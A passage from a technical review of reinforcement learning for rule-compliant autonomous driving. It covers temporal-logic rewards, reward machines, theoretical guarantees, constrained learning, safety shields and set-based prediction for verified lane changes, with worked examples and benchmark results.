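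Meng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems, with ten formulas each and seven random seeds. It succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, while most of the older methods stayed below 10%. Its lead over the best older method was small on the simple moving point, 87.5% to 84.1%. The method had one try per starting position, while the older methods were scored on the best of ten.

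Traffic rules are a poor fit for the method in its present form. It covers neither formulas with "or" nor formulas of the form "always eventually". The crossing rule, G(crossing → F turn), contains both, because "if … then" is a form of "or". A developer could perhaps apply the method to one encounter at a time, by deciding at the start of each encounter when the turn should happen, but Meng and colleagues didn't test it on traffic.

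### Reward machines with clocks

Bozkurt and colleagues designed their reward machines for this kind of rule. Their program translates an STL formula into an automaton with clocks. For the rule "whenever a car cuts in, restore the safe distance within 3 seconds", the automaton starts a new clock at each cut-in. If one car cuts in at second 0 and another at second 2, it runs two clocks, with deadlines at seconds 3 and 5. The policy's state includes the list of clocks, which is much shorter than a full record of the past.

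At each step, the learner receives a reward proportional to the share of the machine's entries in accepting states. A pending deadline doesn't count as accepted, so the learner gets more reward by acting early. The machine also blurs the boundaries of the predicates. In one worked example, a signal on the boundary of the target region counts as half inside and half outside, so the learner gets more reward by staying well clear of the boundary.

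They tested the machines on five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and steering a robotic arm. In each, the policy had to move right, then left, and never go too far in either direction. A harder version also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The competing policies learned from robustness, and either received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or had a network with memory. All of them were trained with PPO for 400,000 steps.

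Without the deadline, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% and beat the competing methods on four of the five tasks. When the deadline was added, the competing methods did much worse, while the reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all attempts. This is good evidence that clocks help with deadlines, although the formulas covered only one moving position and no other road users.

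Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. However, the return reaches 1 only if no deadline is ever pending, so the proof doesn't apply to a car that lawfully takes two seconds to restore its distance. The machine has a limited number of clocks, 50 in the experiments, and treats any further obligation as a violation. Dense traffic could use up the clocks quickly if every rule needs a separate one for every nearby vehicle.

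*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) proposes another reward for all of STL, based on spatiotemporal tubes. These are regions that move and change shape over time, and the trajectory should stay inside them.

### A motion planner with a learned critic

Huang and colleagues applied robustness rewards to real traffic rules. They used an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates the return from each state. The actor is normally a neural network that starts by acting at random, so on a motorway it soon drives off the road. Huang and colleagues replaced this network with a conventional motion planner.

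Every half second, the planner generates a set of 2-second trajectories and discards those that the car can't physically follow or that lead to a collision. It then picks the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost. The cost includes the negative of the critic's estimate for the states along the trajectory, so higher predicted compliance lowers the cost. The critic learns from the results. Exploration comes from random starting points and destinations, and the planner never picks a trajectory at random.

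The aim was to anticipate violations beyond the planner's 2-second horizon, as in the earlier example of the lorry and the no-overtaking sign. Huang and colleagues left out rules that a planner can handle alone, such as speed limits, and chose three others:

- keeping a safe distance,
- staying in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign,
- not driving faster than traffic on the left, except in slow traffic.

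They took 100 scenarios from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contained no such signs, so they inserted one into each scenario at a random position. They trained a separate critic for each rule for 20,000 steps. The reward combined the rule's robustness with a bonus for progress. Without the bonus, the estimated value fell as the car neared its destination, because it had fewer steps left to collect rewards.

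For the no-overtaking rule, they placed a sign at the 300-metre mark and drew a heat map of the critic's estimates along the road. The baseline was the same planner with the current robustness in place of the critic. Its values dropped sharply at 250 m, 50 m before the sign. The critic's values began to fall at about 230 m, 70 m before the sign. They fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car further to the left needs more time to move over.

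The gain is modest. At 30 m/s, the extra 20 m gives the car another 0.7 seconds, which would rarely be enough to finish passing a lorry. The comparison is also uneven because the baseline could detect the sign from only 50 m away and the critic from 100 m. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer detection range rather than from learning.

For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky than the robustness did. These areas included some positions to the side, which accounts for possible lane changes. During training, the critic's predictions came to explain about 90% of the variance in the return. But the average reward per attempt fell from about 300 to 150 early on and stayed there. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be due to overfitting.

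The critic did a poor job of learning the rule about traffic on the left. Its estimates varied erratically during training and across the heat map. This rule depends on the speeds of several other vehicles at once, and Huang and colleagues think it needs more data and longer training.

They conclude that their method outperforms the baseline, but their evidence is training curves and heat maps of selected scenes. They don't report how often either planner broke a rule. The heat maps show that a critic can learn to predict a violation before it happens, but it is still unclear whether the car then commits fewer violations.

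### What theory promises

The usual guarantee in learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It means that after a number of samples the developer can work out in advance, the learned policy is very likely to be nearly as good as the best possible one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a trace complies. "Stop within the next 5 seconds" meets this condition, but "always keep a safe distance" doesn't, because a violation can come at any time.

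Their argument uses two environments that look almost identical. The learner has two actions. At each step, the chosen action takes effect with a small probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal and the second to a permanent failure, and in the other it is the reverse. Repeating the right action for ever reaches the goal with certainty, and repeating the wrong one fails with certainty. But until an action has taken effect at least once, the learner can only guess which environment it is in. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, it needs at least

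N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 10%, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough for every case. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on these environments and found that they needed far more samples as p fell.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached a similar result independently, and Jothimurugan sets out a proof for safety properties. The underlying problem is that a tiny error in a simulator can change which policy is best. Suppose that on the real road, action 1 is always safe and action 2 always leads to a violation. In the simulator, action 1 fails once in 10,000 steps, and action 2 has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to permanent safety. Over an endless drive in the simulator, repeating action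 1 will eventually fail, so the best policy there is to take action 2, which always breaks the rule on the real road.

Developers can avoid the negative result by limiting the length of the task. If an attempt lasts at most 170 steps, as in the ship training, even an "always" rule has been either kept or broken by the end. Knowing the smallest transition probability in advance also helps. But these guarantees assume a finite number of states, so they don't cover a neural network that receives continuous speeds and distances. A policy that is nearly as good as the best one can also still break the rule in a few per cent of attempts.

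A weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit, which means that with unlimited training, the policy's probability of compliance approaches the best achievable value. Earlier methods achieved this only if the discount factor γ was close enough to 1, and the threshold depends on probabilities that aren't known in advance. For example, suppose a car can wait 60 steps for a gap and comply for certain, or go now and comply with a probability of 90%. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for complying, the value of waiting is 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 and the value of going now is 0.9, so the learner goes now. It waits only if γ is above about 0.998.

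Jothimurugan listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges for all LTL formulas without such knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* solved it with an algorithm that converts the formula into a reward machine, then solves a series of ordinary discounted problems whose solutions approach the optimum. The proof again assumes finitely many states, and it gives no bound on training time, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

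### Limiting violations instead of pricing them

With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess how large it needs to be. Constrained RL lets the developer set a limit on violations and finds the penalty during training. The learner maximises its expected return on the condition that the expected number of violations per attempt is at most d. The usual method introduces a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty, and alternates between two updates:

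1. Improve the policy on the score: return − λ × (violations − d).
2. Set λ to max( 0, λ + η × (measured violations − d) ), where η is a small step size.

If the policy breaks the rule more often than the limit allows, λ rises and so does the penalty for each violation. If it stays under the limit, λ falls. In the earlier example, cutting across another ship's bow gained the policy 0.5 points on average. Suppose it does this in 21% of attempts, the limit is 1% and η is 0.5. Then λ rises by 0.5 × (0.21 − 0.01) = 0.1 per round, and after five rounds the manoeuvre no longer increases the policy's total reward.

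The limit can apply to temporal-logic rules as well as simple costs. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), for example, writes traffic laws in LTL and treats them as constraints on the decision process.

This removes the need to guess the penalty, but the constraint still applies only to an average. A limit of 1% permits one violation in a hundred attempts, and the policy can exceed that limit during training, while λ is still adjusting. Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this, because λ then rises with every violation and can never fall, so avoiding violations may eventually outweigh reaching the destination.

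Vacuous satisfaction also weakens the limit on violations. If a rule applies in only 21% of attempts, as in Müller and colleagues' ship scenarios, a policy allowed to break it in 1% of all attempts can break it in almost 5% of the attempts where it applies.

### When a reward is enough

Krasowski and colleagues see the most potential for soft constraints in settings where unsafe actions don't cause major damage. These include training in a simulator and enforcing the low-priority rules in a rulebook, such as those about comfort or traffic flow, which the vehicle may have to break anyway to follow more important ones.

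Rewards also help with rules that require looking further ahead than a planner does, such as the no-overtaking sign. A learned value can steer the car towards the right lane early, while a hard check rejects individual unlawful actions. Krasowski and Althoff trained a ship policy with rule penalties but no hard check, to compare it with their verified policy.

A developer who relies on the reward alone should at least measure how often the policy breaks each rule when that rule applies. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 100 takes 299 independent cases without a violation. If the rule applies in 21% of random scenarios, the developer needs about 1,400 scenarios to get that many cases. A rate just below one in 100 may be acceptable for a rule about keeping right, but it would be far too high for a rule that prevents collisions. Showing that the rate is below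 one in a million would take about 3 million encounters without a violation.

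## Blocking unlawful actions before they are carried out

Unlike a penalty, which follows an unlawful action, a shield checks an action before the vehicle takes it. Krasowski and colleagues call RL provably safe if such a check guarantees safety both during and after training.

### The check and the induction

The check is a safety function, verified(s, a), which equals 1 if a program has proved that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A state's verified set contains the actions for which this function equals 1.

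The function may reject a safe action if the program can't prove that it is safe, but it must never pass an unsafe one. The verified set is therefore often smaller than the set of safe actions.

An action passes if every state it could lead to meets two conditions:

1. The state obeys the rules.
2. The state has at least one verified action of its own.

The second condition extends the guarantee to the whole attempt by induction. If the vehicle starts in a state with a verified action and takes it, then whatever happens, the next state obeys the rules and also has a verified action. The same argument applies to every later action until the attempt ends, though the last state needs no verified action.

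For a rule about order or timing, the state again has to include the automaton state or a timer.

### A car that brakes too late

An invented example shows why the second condition matters. A car approaches a red light on a road divided into cells. Its state is the number of free cells before the stop line and its speed in cells per step. At each step, the car changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves. Its maximum speed is 3, which is 54 km/h if each cell is 5 m long and each step lasts one second.

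Suppose the car has a speed of 3 and three free cells before the line. If it keeps its speed, it ends up just before the line without breaking the rule, so a check that covers only one step allows the action. But at the next step the car can only slow to 2, which takes it over the line.

A two-step check would catch this case and miss the next one. With five free cells, the car can keep its speed for one step and brake to 2 in the next, which uses up all five cells. It crosses the line in the third step, because it can't slow below 1. A check with a fixed horizon has to look ahead for as long as the car needs to stop. The condition on verified actions gives the right answer without a fixed horizon:

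| Free cells at speed 3 | Brake to 2 | Keep 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | verified | verified |
| 3 to 5 | verified | blocked |
| 0 to 2 | blocked | blocked |

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, would call these three groups of states safe, critical and dangerous. In a dangerous state nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action carries too much risk. Rieder and colleagues use the categories to build small decision trees that show an operator why the shield blocked an action, for example because an obstacle was less than 5 m away and only braking was safe. A record of these reasons could support the legally defensible explanations that Manas and colleagues ask for.

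For real vehicles, Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to compute the safety function. A developer can calculate in advance a region that the vehicle can always stay inside with the right action, despite any disturbance within given bounds. The check then only tests whether an action might take the vehicle out of that region. Alternatively, the program can verify each action together with a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking, that ends in a state where the vehicle can safely stay. If no new action passes at the next step, the vehicle continues with the fallback already verified. In traffic, the check must also cover the movements of other road users or ships, which set-based prediction computes.

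### Computing a shield as a game

The light in this example stayed red. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, point out that accelerating towards a green light can be safe at that moment and still leave too little room to stop when the light changes. The car doesn't control the light, so its shield has to work for every possible sequence of colours.

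Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat this as a game between the vehicle and its environment. Their method computes the shield from an LTL safety formula:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that enters an error state when the rule is broken. For G( red → not crossing ), two states are enough.
2. Describe what the environment can do in a second automaton, called the abstraction. Here it contains the car's movement and a light that may change at any step.
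3. Combine the two automata into one game.
4. Find the winning region, which contains the states from which the vehicle can avoid the error for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each of these states, allow the actions that keep the game in the winning region against every move of the environment.

The example has 56 states before the line, one for each combination of free cells (zero to six), speed (four values) and colour (two values). In each step, the car acts and then the environment chooses the next colour. A car that crosses on green wins.

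Removing the losing states in rounds leaves the winning region. The first round removes the states in which the light is red and every action crosses the line. These are speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one. The second round removes the states in which every action either crosses on red or lets the environment move the game to a removed state. The only such state is speed 3 with two free cells on red, because braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells. The third round removes nothing, so 52 states remain, including all the green ones.

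For a car at speed 3 and a green light, the shield is then:

| Free cells | Brake to 2 | Keep 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | blocked | allowed |
| 3 to 5 | allowed | blocked |
| 6 | allowed | allowed |

With two free cells, the shield blocks braking, because a car that brakes there reaches the line at speed 2 and can't stop if the light then turns red. A car that keeps its speed crosses while the light is still green. A fixed rule such as "when in doubt, brake" could therefore cause a violation.

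The 602-state game in Alshiekh and colleagues' running example includes a "paradise state", from which the vehicle always wins. The game enters this state if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. The shield's guarantee therefore holds only while the abstraction is correct.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe this type of shield as both safe and maximally permissive within a correct abstraction. Maximally permissive means that it never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. But the method needs a finite and fairly small set of states. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Developers use other methods for continuous speeds and positions, but these also have limits. For example, Hamilton-Jacobi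 reachability analysis becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Once the program can tell verified actions from the rest, it can either give the learner a set of allowed actions to choose from or change an action after the learner has chosen it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the first method a pre-shield and the second a post-shield. Action masking is a pre-shield, while replacement and projection are post-shields.

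Masking sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and scales up the rest:

masked π(a | s) = verified(s, a) · π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all verified actions b)

Replacement carries out the policy's action if it is verified, and otherwise a substitute r(s) from the verified set:

executed action = a if verified(s, a) = 1, otherwise r(s)

The substitute may be a random verified action or a fixed failsafe such as braking. Projection moves the action to the nearest verified one:

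executed action = the verified action b with the smallest distance to a

Suppose the car has five free cells, a speed of 2 and a red light. Braking and keeping its speed are verified, but accelerating would leave it with two free cells at speed 3, which is a losing state. The policy gives accelerating a probability of 50%. The methods produce these probabilities for what the car actually does:

| Method | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
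| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Replacement, random | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Replacement, braking | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Projection | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Masking keeps the policy's ranking of the verified actions, so it changes exploration least. It suits discrete actions because the program can check them one by one, though the checking time grows in proportion to their number. A deep Q-network also has to restrict its estimate of the next state's value to verified actions. Otherwise the estimate would include rewards from actions that the agent can never take.

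Replacement works with both discrete and continuous actions. If the substitute is a failsafe, the program needs to verify only that one action, however many actions there are. A random substitute encourages exploration, while always using the failsafe makes the learner try it far more often than its policy would. In the example, the policy brakes 20% of the time, but the car brakes 70% of the time. This mismatch can cause problems for PPO, which is designed for data from the current policy.

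Projection suits continuous actions because it needs a meaningful distance between actions. Developers often define the verified set with a control barrier function, a margin h that is positive in safe states and may shrink only at a limited rate. For example, suppose h is the distance to the stop line, the policy sets the speed directly, and h may shrink by at most half its value per second. At 30 m, the highest verified speed is then 15 m/s, so a request for 18 m/s becomes 15 m/s. Projection moves every blocked request to the boundary of the verified set, so the learner tries boundary actions disproportionately often. Krasowski and colleagues found that this leaves few verified actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors can make the projection problem unsolvable.

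Masking continuous actions is harder, since the program can't list them. Krasowski and colleagues proposed what they call the first formulation, which squeezes the whole range of actions into the verified range:

new action = (a − min A) · (max V − min V) / (max A − min A) + min V

where A is the full range and V the verified one. If A runs from −4 to 4 m/s² and V from −2 to 2, a request for 3 becomes 1.5. A request for 1 becomes 0.5, even though 1 was already verified. The method also requires the two ranges to have the same centre. That excludes the typical braking case, where V might run from −4 to −2. They suggest that more flexible shapes could replace these boxes.

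### What the benchmark found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learners (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with discrete and with continuous actions) and ten random seeds for each. All the methods used the same precomputed safe region.

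The shielded learners never violated the safety limits, while the unshielded ones kept violating them even after their rewards had levelled off. The shielded learners converged about as fast as the unshielded ones, or faster. On the quadrotor, replacing actions with random verified ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking and required fewer interventions.

The results depended on what the learner recorded after an intervention. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating and the shield makes the car brake. The four options are:

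| Option | What the learner records |
| --- | --- |
| Naive | Accelerating, with the reward that braking earned |
| Penalty | Accelerating, with that reward minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Braking, with the reward it earned |
| Both | Braking with its reward, and accelerating with the penalty |

The penalty worked best for both replacement and projection, giving the highest reward and the fewest interventions. On average, learners trained with the penalty outperformed the unshielded ones. Recording the safe action helped projection but harmed replacement, most clearly with PPO. This fits the mismatch described above, because replacement tends to change the action more than projection does.

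The case for replacement over masking is weaker in traffic. Neither the pendulum task nor the quadrotor task contained traffic rules or other vehicles. The average for masking also includes the restrictive continuous version, which did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. Krasowski and colleagues say that masking is easy to implement and performs well with discrete actions, so a developer whose policy picks from a short list of manoeuvres has little reason to avoid it. The advice to penalise interventions is better supported, although a badly chosen penalty could teach the learner to avoid interventions by not doing its task.

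### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block any action that has any chance of leading to a violation. On a road where the brakes might slip, such a shield could rule out driving at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposed accepting small risks instead. Learners using its shields committed fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots.

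Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition of risk:

risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping on each tile. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent learned quickly and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal, but it kept falling in throughout training.

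Limiting the risk of a violation at each step can still leave a high risk over many steps. If a shield ensures that each step is lawful with a probability of at least 99%, and the policy takes the full 1% risk every time, the probability of 1,000 lawful steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, assuming the steps are independent. At ten steps per second, a violation is almost certain within 100 seconds. For all 1,000 steps to be lawful with a probability of 99%, the risk per step has to be about one in 100,000.

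Checking each action against a risk threshold doesn't keep the total risk below that threshold, even if the check looks further ahead. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of a violation, then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. With a threshold of 20%, the risky action is allowed at the first choice because its risk is calculated as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The risky action has the same calculated risk at the second choice and is allowed again. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

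Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of this kind can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a car reaches one of two junctions, each with a probability of 50%, and may break a rule in at most half of all runs. A policy that breaks the rule at only one of the junctions is within the limit, but a policy that breaks it at both is not. The shield observes only one junction in any single run, so it can't distinguish these policies. Blocking the violation may interfere with an acceptable policy, while allowing it at both junctions results in a total risk of 100% if the policy breaks the rule at both.

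They therefore propose building a shield gradually. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, and a program then considers adding the policy's choices one at a time, for example from a log. After each addition, the program recomputes the worst total risk that the shield would permit, and keeps the addition only if the total stays within the limit. In the example, the shield would allow the violation at whichever junction came first in the log and block it at the other. The program can also do this during training, but it can change the shield only between attempts, because changes during an attempt would break the guarantee.

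The benefit is clear in a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 20% and a policy trained without regard to safety:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold on each step | 24% | 100% |
| Built during training | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

The threshold shield had no effect here, while the two gradually built shields stayed within the limit and allowed far more than the strictest shield.

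When a rule has a deadline, the risk of breaking it also depends on the time left. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, add the time to the state and compute a lower bound on the probability of still meeting the deadline. The learner explores freely while this bound is high enough, then switches to trying to satisfy the rule. Suppose a ship needs one more successful manoeuvre, each try succeeds with a probability of at least 90%, and a failed try only loses time. To comply with a probability of 99%, the ship has to stop exploring when it has time for only two more tries. The guarantee covers every training episode, including the first, but it allows the deadline to move in some cases.

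### Relying on a model

All these guarantees depend on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which is hard to get right but doesn't have to be exact. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be conformant, meaning that it covers everything the real system might do. A simple model that allows for large disturbances can meet that condition, and developers can test it against recordings. They can also check the model while the vehicle runs, although they may discover a mismatch too late. The vehicle's perception must be accurate within known limits too, because checking an action against the wrong state doesn't show that the action is lawful.

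Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the case where the model's probabilities are unknown. They use samples to estimate an interval for each probability instead of a single value. If an action never led to a violation in 1,000 samples, a single estimate of the probability would be zero. If the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and all the intervals together have to be right with 95% confidence, the interval for this one extends to about 1.05%. With 20,000 samples, it extends to about 0.05%. They design the shield for the worst values within the intervals.

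It limits the total risk with a violation budget. If the policy may break the rule in 1% of attempts, it starts with a budget of 1%. Along with each action, the policy chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities of reaching those states, must not exceed the current budget. For example, if an action leads to an empty road with a probability of 90% and to dense traffic with 10%, the policy could assign 0.5% to the empty road and 5.5% to the traffic, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1. Each budget must also be at least as large as the unavoidable risk in that state.

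Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy within the budget is safe for the whole set of possible models, and that, under mild assumptions, the shield excludes no safe policy. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because the policy has to specify in advance how much risk it will take in each branch, and an ordinary shield doesn't have that information.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. Shields built on single estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout but earned lower rewards until they had more data. In one version of Pac-Man, however, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The evaluation used only 15 episodes per run and three random seeds, so the proof is stronger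 evidence of safety than the measured rates. The samples came from a simulator, so the 95% confidence applies to that simulator and not to real roads.

Other researchers learn the safety information during training. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds an approximate model alongside the policy. Ascari and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will stay safe. They multiply the policy's probability for each manoeuvre by this estimate and rescale the results, which amounts to masking with values between 0 and 1. On a simulated city map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous action instead of the chosen one, this method led to 75% fewer violations than a similar shield that checked one step ahead. Training the network beforehand raised the reduction to 98%.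 Some violations remained, and a learned estimate doesn't provide the guarantee that a verified model does.

Building the model also takes work. Pranger and Könighofer's software, TempestPy, computes shields and connects them to common RL tools. It generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but the developer has to write the model for anything else. TempestPy also lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small state spaces.

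### Shields that block too much

A shield can keep a vehicle safe and still make it useless. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious safety function may leave the learner standing at the side of the road forever.

Much of this caution comes from what the environment can do in the model. In the traffic-light example, the car has to slow down whenever it is three to five cells from a green light at full speed, because the light might turn red without warning. Real lights show amber first. If the model includes one step of amber before every red, and crossing on amber is lawful, the shield allows every action on green, because the car can always either stop in time or cross before red once the light turns amber. But if a faulty light skips amber, the car may run a red light that the first shield would have made it stop for. Legal safety makes a similar trade-off by excluding unlawful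 behaviour by others from the model.

Developers can also limit where the shield operates. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) first verify the trained neural network to find the regions where it might act unsafely, then activate the shield only there. This mainly saves computation, since a shield that blocks too much in a dangerous region will still block too much there.

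### Learners that depend on the shield

A learner may also come to rely on its shield. With naive recording, a policy that proposes running a red light receives the reward for the braking that the shield carried out instead. Because the proposal isn't penalized, the policy doesn't learn to obey the rule, even though the shield makes the vehicle obey it.

Dependence on the shield is harmless if the shield stays on and the model remains correct, and Krasowski and colleagues assume that the shield operates both during and after training. Their benchmark showed that penalising interventions reduces this dependence. Masking needs other measures, because the policy can't propose a blocked action and so is never penalised for one. Adding a shield only after training creates the opposite problem, because the policy has never been overruled.

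A developer can measure how much a trained policy relies on the shield by counting how often the shield intervenes and by running the policy in a simulator with the shield switched off. If the policy then runs every red light, compliance on the road depends entirely on the shield and its model.

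## Verified learning on the road

A shield for a car must check each action against everything other drivers might do. The traffic-light shield came from a game with 56 states, which a program could solve in advance. A motorway has continuous positions and speeds and a changing set of vehicles, so most verified learners for cars run the check while driving. A program computes all the space other vehicles could occupy over the next few seconds. It accepts a manoeuvre only if the car stays out of that space and ends in a state from which it can remain safe.

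### Where another car could be

Set-based prediction uses a vehicle's physical limits to work out everywhere it could be. If the vehicle can't accelerate, brake or swerve harder than a, then after t seconds it must be within ½at² of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With a limit of 8 m/s², that distance is 4 m after one second, 16 m after two and 36 m after three. The distance grows with the square of time, so extending the prediction further ahead soon leaves no free road.

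Assuming that other road users obey traffic rules shrinks the region they could occupy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020), for example, excludes driving backwards on a motorway. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) bases the prediction on formalised traffic rules and also includes road users who may be hidden from view. Because the guarantee depends on what the law requires of other road users, it is one of legal safety.

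Krasowski and colleagues point out that setting the physical limits too wide makes the check impractical, while setting them too narrow makes it unsafe, because it misses things that real drivers do.

The manoeuvre must also end in an invariably safe state, from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. A car that keeps a safe distance on a motorway is in such a state if it can hand over to a cruise controller that provably maintains that distance.

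### One lane change with numbers

This invented example uses Krasowski and colleagues' parameters: a maximum braking deceleration of 11.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.32 seconds, a lane-change time of 2 seconds and a planning horizon of 2.7 seconds. The ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and is planning to move left to pass a slower car. It keeps its speed, so it covers 60 m during the lane change and 81 m by the end of the horizon. Suppose that the other cars stay in their lanes, accelerate at no more than 11.5 m/s² and obey a speed limit of 36 m/s.

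| Other car | Worst case | Gap left | Gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own lane, 70 m ahead, 22 m/s | Brakes fully and stops after 21 m | 31 m when the ego vehicle has left the lane | More than 0 m |
| Left lane, 95 m ahead, 30 m/s | Brakes fully and stops after 39 m | 53 m at 2.7 s | 49 m |
| Left lane, 45 m behind, 30 m/s | Accelerates to 36 m/s and gains 15 m | 30 m at 2.7 s | 29 m |

The last two entries in the right-hand column come from applying the safe-distance formula to the speeds at the end of the horizon. All three gaps are large enough, so the program accepts the lane change.

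Without the speed limit, the prediction would include the possibility that the car behind reaches 61 m/s (220 km/h) and closes to within about 3 m, so the program would reject the manoeuvre.

The lane-change check is also much stricter than the distance rule. For two cars at the same speed, the safe-distance formula requires 9.6 m with these parameters. The lane-change check requires 90.6 m to the car ahead in the left lane, because it allows for that car braking at once while the ego vehicle carries on for 2.7 seconds. If the ego vehicle could abandon the manoeuvre after 0.4 seconds, 21.6 m would be enough. A planner could also reduce the 90.6 m somewhat by finding a trajectory that slows down slightly.

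### Lane changes in recorded motorway traffic

Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018) built an early learner of this kind in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, using the safe braking distance to decide which actions to block. Krasowski and colleagues extended the work with set-based prediction and trained their policies with PPO.

The policy chooses between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and staying in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates many trajectories, discards those that the car can't physically follow, and adds full braking to the end of each remaining one to test whether its final state is invariably safe. The mask removes every choice without a verified trajectory. If no choice is left, a verified adaptive cruise control keeps the car in its lane.

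The scenarios were each about 12.5 seconds long and came from 5.1 hours of highD, the German drone recordings. In each one, the program removed a recorded car, and the policy had to get from that car's starting point to its final position. Krasowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network, one of which (an LSTM) has a memory of earlier observations.

| Policy | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
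| --- | --- | --- |
| No check, with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No check, without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Check, with memory | 0% | 87.5% |
| Check, without memory | 0% | 75.4% |

The policies with the check never violated the safe distance in training or testing, but the human drivers they replaced sometimes did. Some of the missed goals may therefore have been reachable in time only by following too closely.

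The policies trained with the check also came to depend on it. When Krasowski and colleagues switched it off, these policies collided in 23% and 27% of the test scenarios, compared with about 1% for those trained without it, probably because they had never experienced a dangerous situation. When the check was added to a policy trained without it, that policy caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, as often as the better of the two trained with the check. For a developer who trains only in simulation, this is a good argument for letting the policy explore freely and adding the check before release.

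Training with the check needed one million steps instead of three million. But each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, because the program had to verify every possible action, not only the chosen one. Overall, training took about 16 times as long.

Wang and Althoff later built another safe learner using online reachability analysis. The policy's action generates an intended trajectory, and the program keeps a fail-safe trajectory available. They compared this learner with one protected by control barrier functions.

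### Junctions

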